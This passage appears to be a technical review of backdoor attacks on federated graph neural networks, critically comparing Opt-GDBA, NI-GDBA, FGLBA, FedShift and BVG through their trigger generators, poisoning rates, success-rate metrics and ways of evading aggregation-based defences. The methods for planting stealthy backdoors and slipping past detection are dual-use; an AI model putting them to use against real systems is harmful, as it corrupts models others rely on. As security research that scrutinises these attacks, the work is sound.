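Yang and colleagues tested the attack on BITCOIN, MUTAG, PROTEINS, DD, COLLAB and RDT-M5K, a set of Reddit discussion threads. The first four have two classes, COLLAB has three and RDT-M5K has five. The main experiments use 40 clients, 8 of them malicious, and sample 20 in each round. According to a review by Lian and colleagues, the model is a GIN, training lasts 200 rounds (400 for RDT-M5K) and the MUTAG experiments use only 20 clients.

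The poisoning rate of one half is higher than the one fifth that Xu and colleagues used, but each malicious client poisons few graphs. MUTAG has 188 molecules, so none of its 20 clients can hold many more than nine, and a malicious client would poison four or five of them. RDT-M5K has about 5,000 graphs, or at most 125 per client.

*Distributed Backdoor Attacks on Federated Graph Learning* reports that Opt-GDBA, with the learned trigger size, scored between 0.86 and 0.99, and above 0.90 on almost all datasets. Random distributed triggers scored between 0.40 and 0.63, and a random shared trigger between 0.33 and 0.57. Yang and colleagues gave the two random attacks the same number of trigger edges to make them comparable.

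That rule removes one problem with Xu and colleagues' comparison, where the combined trigger grew with every client that joined, but it does not show whether splitting a trigger helps. Lian and colleagues examined nineteen studies, including this one, and found none that compared a split trigger with the same attackers all using the whole trigger. They ran that comparison themselves on images. Adding attackers raised the success rate in every run, by an average of 7.5 to 83.4 points depending on the setting. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the success rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when they tuned both attacks the same way.

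In those image experiments, the benefit of splitting the trigger depended on where the pieces were placed. Four pieces close together, as in the original distributed attack, did no better than the whole trigger. The same pieces in the four corners of the image did better on CIFAR-10 and on traffic sign images, but far worse on Fashion-MNIST, which contains clothing images, with one of the networks. Nobody knows whether this holds for graphs, where a trigger's pieces may already lie many steps apart.

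The comparison between learned and random distributed triggers is more reliable, because both attacks have several malicious clients, each with its own trigger. The gap is also large, with the lowest score for learned triggers on any dataset 23 points above the highest for random ones.

### What a score of 0.5 means

Because Yang and colleagues also count test graphs that already belong to the target class, a model can score well on part of the test set without any backdoor. Let $q$ be the share of test graphs whose true label is the target, $r$ the share of those that keep the target label once they carry the trigger, and $A$ the share of the other graphs that the trigger flips to the target label. The reported score $B$ is then

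$$B = q\,r + (1-q)\,A$$

Xu and colleagues report only $A$, and Lian and colleagues build it into their definition of attack success.

A balanced dataset with two classes has $q=0.5$. If the trigger does nothing and the model is right 80% of the time in both classes, the model gives the target label to 80% of the graphs in the target class and 20% of the others. The score is $0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.2=0.5$. The accuracy cancels out, so the floor is 0.5 whether the model is good or poor. With five equal classes, the floor is 0.2.

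If every graph in the target class keeps its label ($r=1$), the formula gives $A=(B-q)/(1-q)$. This is the minimum value of $A$, because if the trigger changed some of those labels, $A$ would have to be higher to produce the same score. The table uses this formula to convert the reported ranges for two kinds of balanced dataset.

| Attack | Reported score | Least $A$ with two equal classes | Least $A$ with five equal classes |
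|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-GDBA, learned size | 0.86 to 0.99 | 0.72 to 0.98 | 0.83 to 0.99 |
| Random, distributed | 0.40 to 0.63 | 0 to 0.26 | 0.25 to 0.54 |
| Random, shared | 0.33 to 0.57 | 0 to 0.14 | 0.16 to 0.46 |

The random attacks look much weaker after conversion. On a balanced two-class dataset, a score of 0.57 is only seven points better than a trigger with no effect, and a score below 0.5 is not evidence of a backdoor. Opt-GDBA's highest scores drop little and its lowest drop more. Its low of 0.86 could mean that 28% of the graphs the attacker wanted to flip did not flip.

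Real datasets are often unbalanced, so the choice of target label affects the attack success rate. DD has 691 graphs in one class and 487 in the other. If the model predicts each class about as often as it occurs, a trigger with no effect would have a success rate of about 0.59 when the target is the larger class and about 0.41 when it is the smaller one. An attacker could therefore report a higher success rate just by changing the target label.

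### Whether the poisoning does the work

A second baseline, the trigger's success rate on a clean model, matters more for learned triggers than for random ones. The generator is trained to find changes that make a model output the target label, and some such changes exist for nearly any model, even an unpoisoned one. A high success rate may therefore come partly from the backdoor and partly from weaknesses the model already had. Training a generator against a clean federated model and measuring how often its triggers succeed would separate the two, much as Zhang and colleagues planted their random trigger in test graphs for a clean model.

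Another attack, NI-GDBA, gives an idea of how large this second part can be. Its malicious clients train honestly, without poisoning anything, and fit trigger generators to the model only after training ends. *Hide and Find* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it on six datasets and reported success rates of 1.00 on three of them, 0.59 and 0.66 on two others, and 0.12 on the last.

Poisoning still has a purpose in Opt-GDBA, but the 0.99 for a learned trigger and the 0.63 for a random one measure somewhat different things. The random trigger can succeed through the backdoor or by disrupting the graph, while the learned one can also exploit weak spots the model already has.

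### Removing parts of the generator

Yang and colleagues tested what each module of the generator contributed by removing modules and measuring the score on BITCOIN. The complete generator scored 0.99, and removing modules lowered the score to as little as 0.63. Random distributed triggers also reached 0.63 in their best result on any dataset, so without its learned parts the generator had no visible advantage over the best random result. On the two-class conversion above, the drop is from 0.98 to 0.26.

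The ablation supports the claim that learning matters on BITCOIN, but it covers only that dataset. On COLLAB, placement made almost no difference to Zhang and colleagues' random triggers, so the generator's scoring and clustering might add little there, in which case any gain would have to come from the trigger's shape or size. An ablation on a dataset like COLLAB would show whether the generator needs all its parts.

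### More malicious clients, and how visible the triggers are

Yang and colleagues made 20% of clients malicious in their main experiments and also tried 10% and 30%. The attack generally did better with more malicious clients, as one would expect from the averaging. With 20 clients sampled per round, these shares give two, four or six malicious updates on average. In the crude model from earlier, where honest training removes a tenth of the backdoor each round, the backdoor's strength would level off near 0.53, 0.71 and 0.81. Going from 10% to 20% should therefore help the attacker more than going from 20% to 30%.

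Yang and colleagues measured the structural similarity between graphs with and without triggers, and they take the scores as evidence that the triggers are hard to detect. These scores depend heavily on graph size. A four-node trigger can change at most six pairs of nodes. An average DD graph has 716 edges, so it will look almost unchanged whatever the trigger's shape. In a MUTAG molecule with about 20 edges, the same trigger could change a number of pairs equal to 30% of its edge count.

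The comparison also requires the original graph, which a defender lacks because whoever runs the finished model receives only the altered input. A defender would have to judge whether the graph looks normal for its kind. A similarity score doesn't measure this, since an impossible bond between two atoms changes the score as little as a plausible one.

The generator picks the nodes that matter most to the model, but an attacker may only be able to rewire certain nodes, such as a fraudster's own accounts. The attacker could restrict the generator to those nodes, but the attack would then succeed less often, and the experiments don't measure by how much.

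### The attack with less poisoned data

Two features of the experimental design favour the attacker. Yang and colleagues spread the training graphs evenly over the clients, so each malicious client's generator learns from graphs similar to the test graphs. The server also takes a plain average, so the main results show that the backdoor survives averaging with the other clients' updates, but not whether it would survive a server that filters updates. They also describe the attack as persistent, which depends on how later clean training affects it.

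Liu, Li and colleagues compared Opt-GDBA with their own attack under harder conditions. As in the original experiments, 20% of clients were malicious, but each poisoned only 10% of its graphs. If all clients hold equally many graphs, that makes 2% of all training graphs, compared with 10% in the original experiments. They used GAT models and 40 rounds of training, and every trigger covered 10% of a graph's nodes. The table gives their success rates for four attacks, including GTA, an older generator-based attack designed for ordinary training.

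| Dataset | Clean accuracy under Opt-GDBA | Random distributed | Opt-GDBA | GTA | NI-GDBA (no poisoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DD | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.59 |
| NCI109 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.12 |
| FRANKENSTEIN | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Eth-Phish&Hack | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gossipcop | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

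Learned triggers beat random ones on all six datasets, which agrees with Yang and colleagues. The advantage ranged from 2 points on DD to 54 on FRANKENSTEIN. GTA beat Opt-GDBA on every dataset, including by 83 points on Eth-Phish&Hack, a balanced set of Ethereum transaction graphs. This casts some doubt on whether Opt-GDBA's way of scoring and clustering nodes is better than GTA's older generator, at least with so few poisoned graphs. However, Liu, Li and colleagues had no reason to tune a competitor's attack carefully, and GAT, the trigger size and the short training all differ from the settings Yang and colleagues designed Opt-GDBA for.

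The paper doesn't state which test graphs count towards success, but the Ethereum results indicate that graphs from the target class almost certainly don't. The classes there are equal in size and the model classifies 91% of clean graphs correctly, so if the target class counted, a trigger with no effect would score about 0.5. The random triggers' score of 0.05 would then mean that they drove most of the target class away from the target label. If the target class is excluded, a trigger with no effect would score about 0.09 through ordinary misclassification, and Opt-GDBA's 0.16 is only slightly better than that.

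The result on DD differs most from the original. Yang and colleagues report at least 0.86 on every dataset. Even if the attacker aimed at the larger class, this would mean that at least 66% of the remaining graphs flipped, whereas Liu, Li and colleagues measured 3%. The way of counting therefore explains only a small part of the difference. The rest must come from the conditions, and the fivefold cut in poisoned graphs is an obvious candidate. DD is also a small dataset, and Liu, Li and colleagues gave it only two malicious clients, so very few graphs were poisoned in all.

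Some of the models trained under Opt-GDBA had barely learned the main task. They were 65% accurate on DD and 59% accurate on FRANKENSTEIN, where always guessing the larger class would be right 59% and 55% of the time, respectively. A backdoor in a model that weak is of little use, since nobody would deploy it.

On small graphs, the trigger has too few nodes for the shape module to make much difference. An average FRANKENSTEIN graph has 17 nodes, so a trigger of 10% has about two nodes and one possible edge. Opt-GDBA still reached 0.85 on FRANKENSTEIN, so its success there must have come mostly from the choice of nodes or from changes to their features. The limited role of shape may also explain part of the gap between Opt-GDBA and GTA, if GTA makes better use of features.

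Liu, Li and colleagues report that success rates for the existing attacks dropped by between 25.6% and 53.3% on average as the malicious share of clients fell from 20% to 5%. A learned trigger may well need fewer poisoned graphs than a random one to reach the same success rate, but averaging still dilutes it. The scores above 0.9 were obtained with a fifth of the clients malicious and half of their data poisoned.

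## Attacks that make the trigger or the malicious update hard to notice

A malicious client that poisons its graphs can be detected through its update or its trigger. The server normally sees the update, which the false labels make different from honest ones, and whoever runs the finished model can examine the input that contains the trigger. Three attacks published between 2024 and 2026 try to leave less evidence. Two of them get much of their effect from a search that starts only after training, and in those two it is hard to tell a planted backdoor from a weakness the model would have had anyway.

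### NI-GDBA: honest training, then a search

Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *NI-GDBA*, call their attack non-intrusive because the malicious clients do not modify their training data. Earlier attacks on federated graph learning all do, and so risk lowering accuracy on the main task, according to *Fend for Yourself!*, a paper about defences by Zhu, Mao and colleagues.

Once training ends, a malicious client freezes the final global model's weights $\theta^*$ and uses its own clean graphs to train a generator $g_\omega$ that alters a graph until the model outputs the target label. In outline, the client solves

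$$\min_\omega \sum_{G\in D_i} \ell\big(f_{\theta^*}(G\oplus g_\omega(G)),\,y_t\big)$$

This is close to the generator step in Opt-GDBA, except that the model is fixed and unpoisoned, so the generator can exploit only the model's existing weaknesses. Researchers usually call this an adversarial attack, as do Liu, Li and colleagues, whose team includes all four researchers who proposed NI-GDBA. Zhu and colleagues use the term "natural" backdoor.

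The attacker sends an honest update, so no aggregation rule can identify the attacker by inspecting it. Averaging doesn't weaken the attack either, because there is no poisoned signal to dilute. Anyone who obtains the final weights and has some suitable graphs could run the same search, although federated learning makes this easier by giving the weights to every participant. Honest training doesn't hide the altered input, which still has to go unnoticed when the attacker uses it.

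Edges are either present or absent and the objective has many local minima, so such attacks often converge slowly or not at all, according to Liu, Li and colleagues.

The experiments in *Hide and Find* allow a comparison with attacks that do poison data. They kept four malicious clients (two on DD) and added honest ones, which lowered the malicious share from 20% to 5%, while the poisoning rate stayed at 10%. The table averages the reported attack success rates over the paper's six graph-level datasets.

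| Malicious share of clients | Random distributed | Opt-GDBA | GTA | NI-GDBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| 10% | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.88 |

GTA is stronger than NI-GDBA when a fifth of the clients are malicious, but much weaker when a twentieth are. NI-GDBA's apparent improvement as the malicious share grows comes almost entirely from one dataset, Mutagenicity, where its success rate rises from 0.12 to 0.29 and then to 0.95. On the other five datasets it averages about 0.85, 0.85 and 0.87, as expected from an attack with no malicious updates for aggregation to dilute.

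The 0.95 success rate looks doubtful. At a 5% share, NI-GDBA and the paper's own attack both have a success rate of 0.95 and a clean accuracy of 0.74 on Mutagenicity, while the other three attacks have a clean accuracy of 0.63. Malicious clients that train honestly should not raise accuracy by 11 points, so one row may be a copy of the other.

NI-GDBA succeeds always or nearly always on the three datasets with the most features per node: FRANKENSTEIN (780), Gossipcop (310) and Eth-Phish&Hack (5,000). With one exception, it does worse on DD (89), NCI109 (38) and Mutagenicity (14). This may be because more features give the search more room to find a change that works. If so, the success rates reflect how the datasets encode their nodes as much as how good the attack is.

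### FGLBA: a separate trigger for each node

In *FGLBA*, Lu, Hu and colleagues (2024) study the node-level setting, where the attacker wants particular nodes to receive the target label. They argue that earlier studies mostly adapted attacks from ordinary graph learning or federated image classification, and so largely neglected how effective the triggers are and how well the malicious models blend in.

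One attack uses a generator that takes a target node's features and neighbourhood as input and makes a trigger for that node. A fixed trigger has the same shape whether its target is a well-connected account or one with two contacts, and it may work on only one of them, whereas the generator can adjust the trigger to each.

FGLBA mainly hides the malicious update. Several malicious clients optimise their models together so that server-side defences do not catch them. The usual threat model assumes that each malicious client trains separately, but an attacker who already controls all of those clients needs little more to coordinate them. Keeping an update close to the honest ones limits how much of the backdoor it can carry in one round, and coordination presumably lets the attackers recover some of that strength as a group.

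Lu and colleagues describe the training as bilevel optimisation, meaning that one optimisation problem contains another. In outline, with $v$ for a node and leaving out the terms that keep the model inconspicuous, such a problem looks like this:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{v\in \text{clean}} \ell\big(f_\theta(v),y_v\big)+\sum_{v\in \text{poisoned}} \ell\big(f_\theta(v\oplus g_{\omega^*}(v)),y_t\big)$$

$$\text{where}\quad \omega^*=\arg\min_\omega \sum_{v} \ell\big(f_\theta(v\oplus g_\omega(v)),y_t\big)$$

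The second line finds the best generator for the current model, and the first line trains the model against that generator. Solving the inner problem again after each small change to the model would take too long, so attackers alternate between updating the generator and updating the model, as Opt-GDBA does.

Lu and colleagues report that FGLBA outperformed all the baseline attacks on four real-world datasets and bypassed six defences, both classical and recent. The six come from general federated learning, where most defences examine clients' updates, so bypassing them is good evidence that the malicious updates are hard to detect but weaker evidence that the triggers are.

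Other defences, several of which *FedLSG* lists among its baselines, look for node-level triggers in the graph itself. Prune removes edges between nodes with dissimilar features, since connected nodes in many graphs tend to be alike. OD trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, and treats nodes that it rebuilds poorly as suspect. Attacks on ordinary graph learning had already adapted to such checks. UGBA makes triggers that resemble their target nodes, and DPGBA makes triggers that match the statistics of the original graph. A generator that reads the target's features could also aim for this resemblance, but Lu and colleagues say they tailor the trigger to make misclassification more likely.

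### FedShift: a mild poison and a later search

*Hide and Find* presents FedShift, an attack that combines poisoning with the search used in NI-GDBA. Liu, Li and colleagues argue that each method can offset the other's drawback. With poisoning, honest clients' updates smooth out the planted signal, and poisoning more data to compensate makes the attacker easier to detect. Searching after training leaves nothing to detect but starts from scratch.

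Before federated training begins, each malicious client trains a graph attention network on its own data. This local model turns every graph into an embedding, a vector taken from the layer just before the classifier. The client groups the embeddings of its target-class graphs into three clusters and trains a generator to alter other graphs so that their embeddings move towards the nearest cluster centre. Liu, Li and colleagues call the alteration a shifter. The generator minimises

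$$L_1=\lambda_{\text{dist}}\big(1-\cos(v_p,c_{\text{near}})\big)+\lambda_{\text{homo}}L_{\text{homo}}+\lambda_{\text{ce}}\,\ell\big(f(G_p),y_s\big)$$

where $v_p$ is the altered graph's embedding, $c_{\text{near}}$ the nearest centre and $y_s$ the graph's true label. The first term pulls the graph towards the target class. The last pulls the other way, so that the local model still gives the graph its true label. The middle term adds a penalty for every edge whose two ends have features less similar than a set threshold, which discourages alterations that look out of place next to their neighbours.

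The shifter changes node features but not edges. By default, it affects 10% of a graph's nodes, and the main experiments also limit it to 10% of the feature dimensions. The poisoned graphs keep their true labels, unlike those in the attacks of Xu and colleagues and Yang and colleagues. FedShift is designed to hide both the trigger and the update. The graph looks much as before, and a client that trains on correctly labelled graphs should produce a fairly ordinary update.

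The second stage starts when training ends. The client freezes the global model and goes on training the same generator with a new objective:

$$L_2=\ell\big(f_{\theta^*}(G_p),\,y_t\big)+\lambda_{\text{homo}}L_{\text{homo}}$$

The generator is now meant to push graphs across the boundary instead of keeping them on the safe side. The malicious clients attack by combining their perturbations in one graph.

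FedShift plants its backdoor through the effect of mildly altered graphs on the global model's weights. The perturbation that triggers the misclassification comes from a search after training, and malicious clients never train the shared model on it. The search does not have to be repeated for each input, because the finished generator can alter any new graph.

### How much the planting contributes

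It isn't obvious why the first stage should plant a backdoor. The model trains on graphs from outside the target class that carry the shifter but keep their true labels, and Liu, Li and colleagues favour the graphs furthest from that class. This seems to teach the model to ignore the shifter, much as adversarial training with correct labels makes a model more robust. The altered graphs may instead draw the classes closer together and make the boundary easier to cross later, but the experiments do not test this.

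Liu, Li and colleagues tested the attack with parts removed. The table gives success rates when 10% of the malicious clients' graphs are poisoned. In the third column, the clients also keep adjusting their generators to the global model during federated training.

| Dataset | Planting only | Planting, tuned during training | Planting, then search | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DD | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
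| NCI109 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| FRANKENSTEIN | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Eth-Phish&Hack | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Gossipcop | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The search after training adds the most, about 25 points on average, and tuning during training adds nothing once the search is used. Liu, Li and colleagues reach the same conclusion, calling the search the key and sufficient step. Planting alone looks strong on Gossipcop but not on NCI109, where the model mislabels 44% of clean graphs. If those errors fall evenly on both classes, a shifter with no effect would score close to the 0.42 in the table.

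The study did not test searching without planting under the same conditions. The nearest substitute is NI-GDBA at a 10% malicious share, which reached 1.00 on the last three datasets, so planting cannot have added anything there. It reached 0.65 on DD, 0.59 on NCI109 and 0.29 on Mutagenicity, which is 8, 18 and 40 points below the fourth column.

Those gaps could have another cause. The first stage slightly alters the global model, but it also leaves the attacker with a generator already trained on a similar model. The attacker would keep this second advantage even if the client then trained honestly on unaltered graphs. Liu, Li and colleagues found that FedShift needed 98.3% fewer epochs than NI-GDBA to reach the same success rate, or 90.3% fewer without the tuning during training. They counted epochs in the search stage, which leaves out the earlier training of the generator. A pretrained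 generator would explain much of this saving whether or not the model contains a backdoor.

The small amount of poisoned data also suggests this. With a 5% malicious share on DD, 40 clients hold about 24 training graphs each if the graphs are split equally. Each of the two malicious clients then poisons about two graphs, yet FedShift succeeds 85% of the time, compared with 71% for NI-GDBA, which poisons none. FedShift's success rate also stayed roughly level when the poisoning rate rose from 10% to 30%. Liu, Li and colleagues present this as a sign that the attack needs few poisoned graphs, but the result could be the same if the poisoned graphs mattered little.

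### FedShift's results and its measure of stealth

FedShift's success rate was the highest, or within a point of the highest, on every dataset and at every share of malicious clients. The next table shows the results with 10% of clients malicious (4 of 40, or 2 of 20 on DD).

| Dataset | FedShift success | NI-GDBA success | GTA success | Opt-GDBA success | Clean accuracy, FedShift | Clean accuracy, NI-GDBA |
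|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DD | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| NCI109 | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.09 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| FRANKENSTEIN | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Eth-Phish&Hack | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Gossipcop | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

Since NI-GDBA poisons nothing, its clean accuracy should match that of an unattacked model. FedShift's clean accuracy is 6 points higher on NCI109 and 9 points higher on Mutagenicity. Poisoning is unlikely to improve a model that much, so the runs probably differed in something besides the attack. The ablation study raises the same doubt. At the same poisoning rate, its runs of the complete attack succeeded only 69% of the time on NCI109 and 67% on Mutagenicity, with clean accuracy of 0.57 and 0.66. FedShift's clearest leads over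 NI-GDBA are on these two datasets, so they depend on which set of runs is more reliable.

To measure stealth, Liu, Li and colleagues ran all the attacks against three aggregation rules and compared what survived. They scored each attack by

$$\text{AAS}=\text{ASR}\cdot\text{OA}^{\text{ASR}}$$

with ASR for the attack success rate and OA for clean accuracy. An attack that always succeeds scores exactly the model's clean accuracy, so the same perfect attack gets 0.61 on FRANKENSTEIN and 0.93 on the Ethereum data. FedShift scored an average of 4.9% above the best competitor.

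This score measures stealth only indirectly. NI-GDBA's updates are honest, so the rules have no malicious updates to detect, yet its score on DD was 0.62 under one rule and 0.44 under the other two. The difference must come from the models that the rules produced, and FedShift's score includes the same effect. A more direct test would measure how far the malicious updates lie from the honest ones, but the paper does not report that distance.

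Its evidence on the trigger's visibility is also indirect. A trigger that leaves the edges alone would pass a check on the number of bonds per atom, but molecule datasets usually use node features to record which element each atom is. On Mutagenicity, 10% of the 14 features is about one feature, and changing it would turn an atom into another element or into something that is not an element. The penalty on dissimilar neighbours does not rule this out. On a transaction network, where features are often amounts or counts, an attacker has more believable values to choose from.

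FedShift's rule for choosing nodes probably matters little on some of these datasets. It picks the nodes with the highest clustering coefficient, the share of a node's pairs of neighbours that are connected to each other. Gossipcop graphs average 57.5 nodes and 56.5 edges, one edge fewer than nodes, as in a tree. Trees contain no triangles, so every node's coefficient is zero and the rule cannot favour any of them. FedShift still succeeds almost every time on Gossipcop.

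### Missing comparisons

All three attacks train a generator using the copy of the global model that federated learning gives every client. The evidence for their stealth is mainly what they get past or avoid, with little direct evidence of how their inputs look to a defender. Their results are also hard to compare, because FGLBA attacks single nodes while the experiments in *Hide and Find* attack whole graphs, leaving no common dataset or success rate on which to rank them.

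*Hide and Find* compares the attacks at equal poisoning rates, but FedShift and NI-GDBA also tune their generators against the final model. GTA and Opt-GDBA, as tested, do not, although they could without poisoning more data. Without this final tuning, FedShift averages 0.75, compared with 0.61 for GTA at a 10% malicious share, but on Mutagenicity it scores 0.64 to GTA's 0.73. The true gaps may be wider or narrower, since *Hide and Find* doesn't give the malicious share for its ablation study.

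Liu, Li and colleagues repeated each experiment five times with different random seeds, but their tables show only averages, so readers can't tell how much results varied between runs. The NI-GDBA figures come from the group that proposed the attack, and the Opt-GDBA figures come from competitors. An independent team could start replication with Mutagenicity, where NI-GDBA's success rate is 0.12, 0.29 or 0.95 depending on how many honest clients take part in training that the attack doesn't affect.

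## Backdoors when parties hold different features of the same nodes

In every attack described so far, each client had a complete copy of the shared model, and in most of them a malicious client could also relabel its own data. In the vertical setting, a party knows some features of every node and perhaps some of the edges, but it trains only one part of the model and normally sees no labels.

### How the parties train one model

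Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2020) proposed an early design for this kind of training in *Vertically Federated Graph Neural Network for Privacy-Preserving Node Classification*. Their example has three companies with the same customers. One has data on the customers' social links, and the other two have data on their payments. Each has different features, and the first also has the labels.

The companies first use secret sharing, a cryptographic method, to compute a starting state for every node from all their features without revealing those features. Each company then runs message passing over its own edges only, because joint message passing could reveal which nodes are connected. This gives each company its own embedding of every node. A server combines the embeddings and runs the next layers of the network, and the company with the labels computes the prediction and the training loss.

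On Cora, a network of 2,708 scientific papers linked by citations, two parties that each held half the features and edges reached about 61% accuracy alone and 79% to 81% together. A single model trained on the pooled data reached 81.5%. With four parties, the best accuracy fell to 73%, because each party had fewer edges to pass messages along.

Attack studies mostly use a simpler arrangement without a separate server. The party with the labels is the active party and the others are passive. Party $k$ runs its own graph neural network $f_k$, called its bottom model, on the part of its graph within reach of node $i$, written $G_i^k$. It sends the resulting embedding $H_i^k$ to the active party, whose top model $F$ makes the prediction:

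$$\hat{y}_i = F(H_i^1,\dots,H_i^K),\qquad H_i^k=f_k(G_i^k)$$

The active party compares the prediction with the true label, updates the top model and sends each party the gradient $\partial \ell/\partial H_i^k$, which measures how the loss changes with that party's embedding. Each party uses its gradient to update its bottom model. After training, all parties must still take part in every prediction, because the model needs all their features.

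In *Privacy-preserving design of graph neural networks with applications to vertical federated learning* (2023), one party holds the whole graph with all its features and the other holds only the labels, so the first party, if malicious, would control the model's entire input. In *A Vertical Federated Learning Framework for Graph Convolutional Network* (Ni, Xu and colleagues, 2021), two parties exchange encrypted intermediate results. Encryption protects privacy but could also make it harder for one party to check what the other sends.

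### What changes for an attacker

The random-trigger attacks and Opt-GDBA plant triggers in graphs from other classes and change their labels, but a passive party has no labels to change. It also can't fit a trigger generator to the complete model, as NI-GDBA and FedShift do, because it has only its own bottom model and learns about the rest through the gradients.

The attacker's embeddings go straight into the top model, so the attack doesn't have to survive averaging. Aggregation rules that compare clients' updates can't be used, because the parties' bottom models take different inputs. The attacker can also add the trigger at test time without access to the victim's data, because it computes part of every prediction. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* that the active party can't easily remove a suspected attacker,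 because losing one party's embeddings usually means rebuilding the whole system.

### How BVG uses four known nodes

*Backdoor Attack on Vertical Federated Graph Neural Network Learning* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024; published at IJCAI 2025) presents an attack called BVG for this setting. The attacker is a passive party that knows four training nodes of the target class. It can't change their labels, but they already have the label it wants. In each training step it adds the trigger to these nodes before computing their embeddings, so the top model trains on the trigger only in combination with the target label.

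The known nodes also let the attacker improve the trigger. For a node of the target class, the active party's loss measures how far the prediction is from the target label, so the returned gradient shows how to push an embedding towards that label. For any other node, the gradient points towards that node's own class. An attacker who didn't know which nodes belonged to the target class couldn't tell which gradients to follow. With the known nodes $V_P$, it combines the gradients with the derivatives of its own bottom model and updates the trigger $\delta$:

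$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_\epsilon\Big(\delta-\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\Big(\sum_{i\in V_P}\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial H_i}\frac{\partial H_i}{\partial \delta}\Big)\Big)$$

The function $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only the sign of each value, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ clips the trigger to a limit $\epsilon$. In the experiments, $\alpha$ is 0.2 and $\epsilon$ is at most 0.1. If the limit applies to each feature separately, as is usual with this method, every step is large enough to move each feature's change to $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$, so training determines only the sign.

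### A trigger spread over the neighbourhood

BVG's trigger changes feature values but not edges. Yang, Chen and colleagues reason that the attacker can't attach a new subgraph because all parties know the full list of nodes. An attacker could still change edges between existing nodes in its own data, and the researchers tested such an attack.

The trigger has one set of changes for the target node, another for its direct neighbours and a third for nodes two steps away:

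$$a(G_p,\delta)=\big(x_p+\delta^0,\; X_{1\text{-hop}}+\delta^1,\; X_{2\text{-hop}}+\delta^2\big)$$

Here $x_p$ holds the features of node $p$, and the two $X$ terms hold those of its neighbours at each distance. Yang, Chen and colleagues call this a multi-hop trigger. It stops at two hops because the bottom models have two layers, so nodes further away don't affect the embedding. Spreading the trigger keeps clean neighbours from diluting it. If a layer averages a node with its two neighbours, changing only the node shifts the average by a third of that change, while making the same change to all three shifts it by the full amount. All nodes at the same distance receive the same change, so the trigger fits a neighbourhood of any shape.

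To use the backdoor, the attacker waits until the active party requests the embedding of a node that the attacker wants misclassified. The attacker then adds the finished trigger to its own features for that node and its neighbours, computes the embedding and sends it. It can make this change in a temporary copy of its features, which would leave the embeddings it sends for the neighbours unaffected.

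### Backdoor retention

Four nodes are very few among thousands, and without further measures BVG's success rate swung widely from one training epoch to the next. The attacker can't measure the success rate during training, because it never sees the predictions. Instead it adds the trigger to ten random nodes, whose labels it need not know, and computes the average cosine similarity of their embeddings:

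$$E=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\cos(H_i,H_j)$$

When the trigger dominates, ten quite different nodes get almost the same embedding and $E$ comes close to 1. Yang, Chen and colleagues found that $E$ followed the success rate closely, although a high $E$ does not prove that the shared embedding leads to the target label. From the sixth epoch on, the attacker accepts a new bottom model and trigger only if $E$ exceeds a threshold, set between 0.9 and 0.985 depending on the dataset and architecture. Otherwise it restores the previous epoch's model and trigger. This almost removed the swings with GAT and clearly reduced them with the other two architectures.

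Retention stabilizes the backdoor only while the attacker is still poisoning. A durability test in this setting would have the attacker send clean embeddings for a while as all parties keep training, then try the trigger again.

### Success rates and missing baselines

Yang, Chen and colleagues used the citation networks Cora, Cora_ml (2,810 nodes) and Pubmed (19,717 nodes). They divided the features and edges equally between two parties, so the attacker held half of each. The bottom models were GCN, GAT or SGC, a simplified GCN. The table shows the attack's success rate for triggers of different reach, in per cent and averaged over five runs. It also gives the full attack's clean accuracy and the success rate of VILLAIN, an attack designed for vertical learning without graphs that adds its trigger directly to the embedding.

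| Bottom model | Dataset | BVG, node only | BVG, one hop | BVG, two hops | VILLAIN | Clean accuracy, BVG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Cora | 74.13 | 98.23 | 98.86 | 99.00 | 65.26 |
| GCN | Cora_ml | 58.30 | 99.80 | 99.98 | 97.34 | 76.50 |
| GCN | Pubmed | 80.13 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 94.96 | 71.34 |
| GAT | Cora | 61.27 | 89.47 | 99.12 | 94.52 | 63.72 |
| GAT | Cora_ml | 41.23 | 86.00 | 99.92 | 90.48 | 75.58 |
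| GAT | Pubmed | 89.08 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 86.98 | 73.28 |
| SGC | Cora | 89.08 | 99.14 | 99.76 | 99.34 | 65.30 |
| SGC | Cora_ml | 59.53 | 97.20 | 99.98 | 98.72 | 74.94 |
| SGC | Pubmed | 93.32 | 99.50 | 99.90 | 99.10 | 70.64 |

Extending the trigger to direct neighbours adds about 25 points on average, and extending it to the second hop adds three more, mostly with GAT. The paper reports 99.86 for GCN on Cora in its main results, instead of 98.86. With the lower figure, VILLAIN would be slightly ahead there, but BVG leads everywhere else. The attack that adds edges to the four known nodes succeeded between 45% and 83% of the time.

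With one known node instead of four, BVG still succeeded more than 80% of the time on Cora and did well on the other two datasets. With three or four parties, which left the attacker a smaller share of the data, its success rate fell only slightly.

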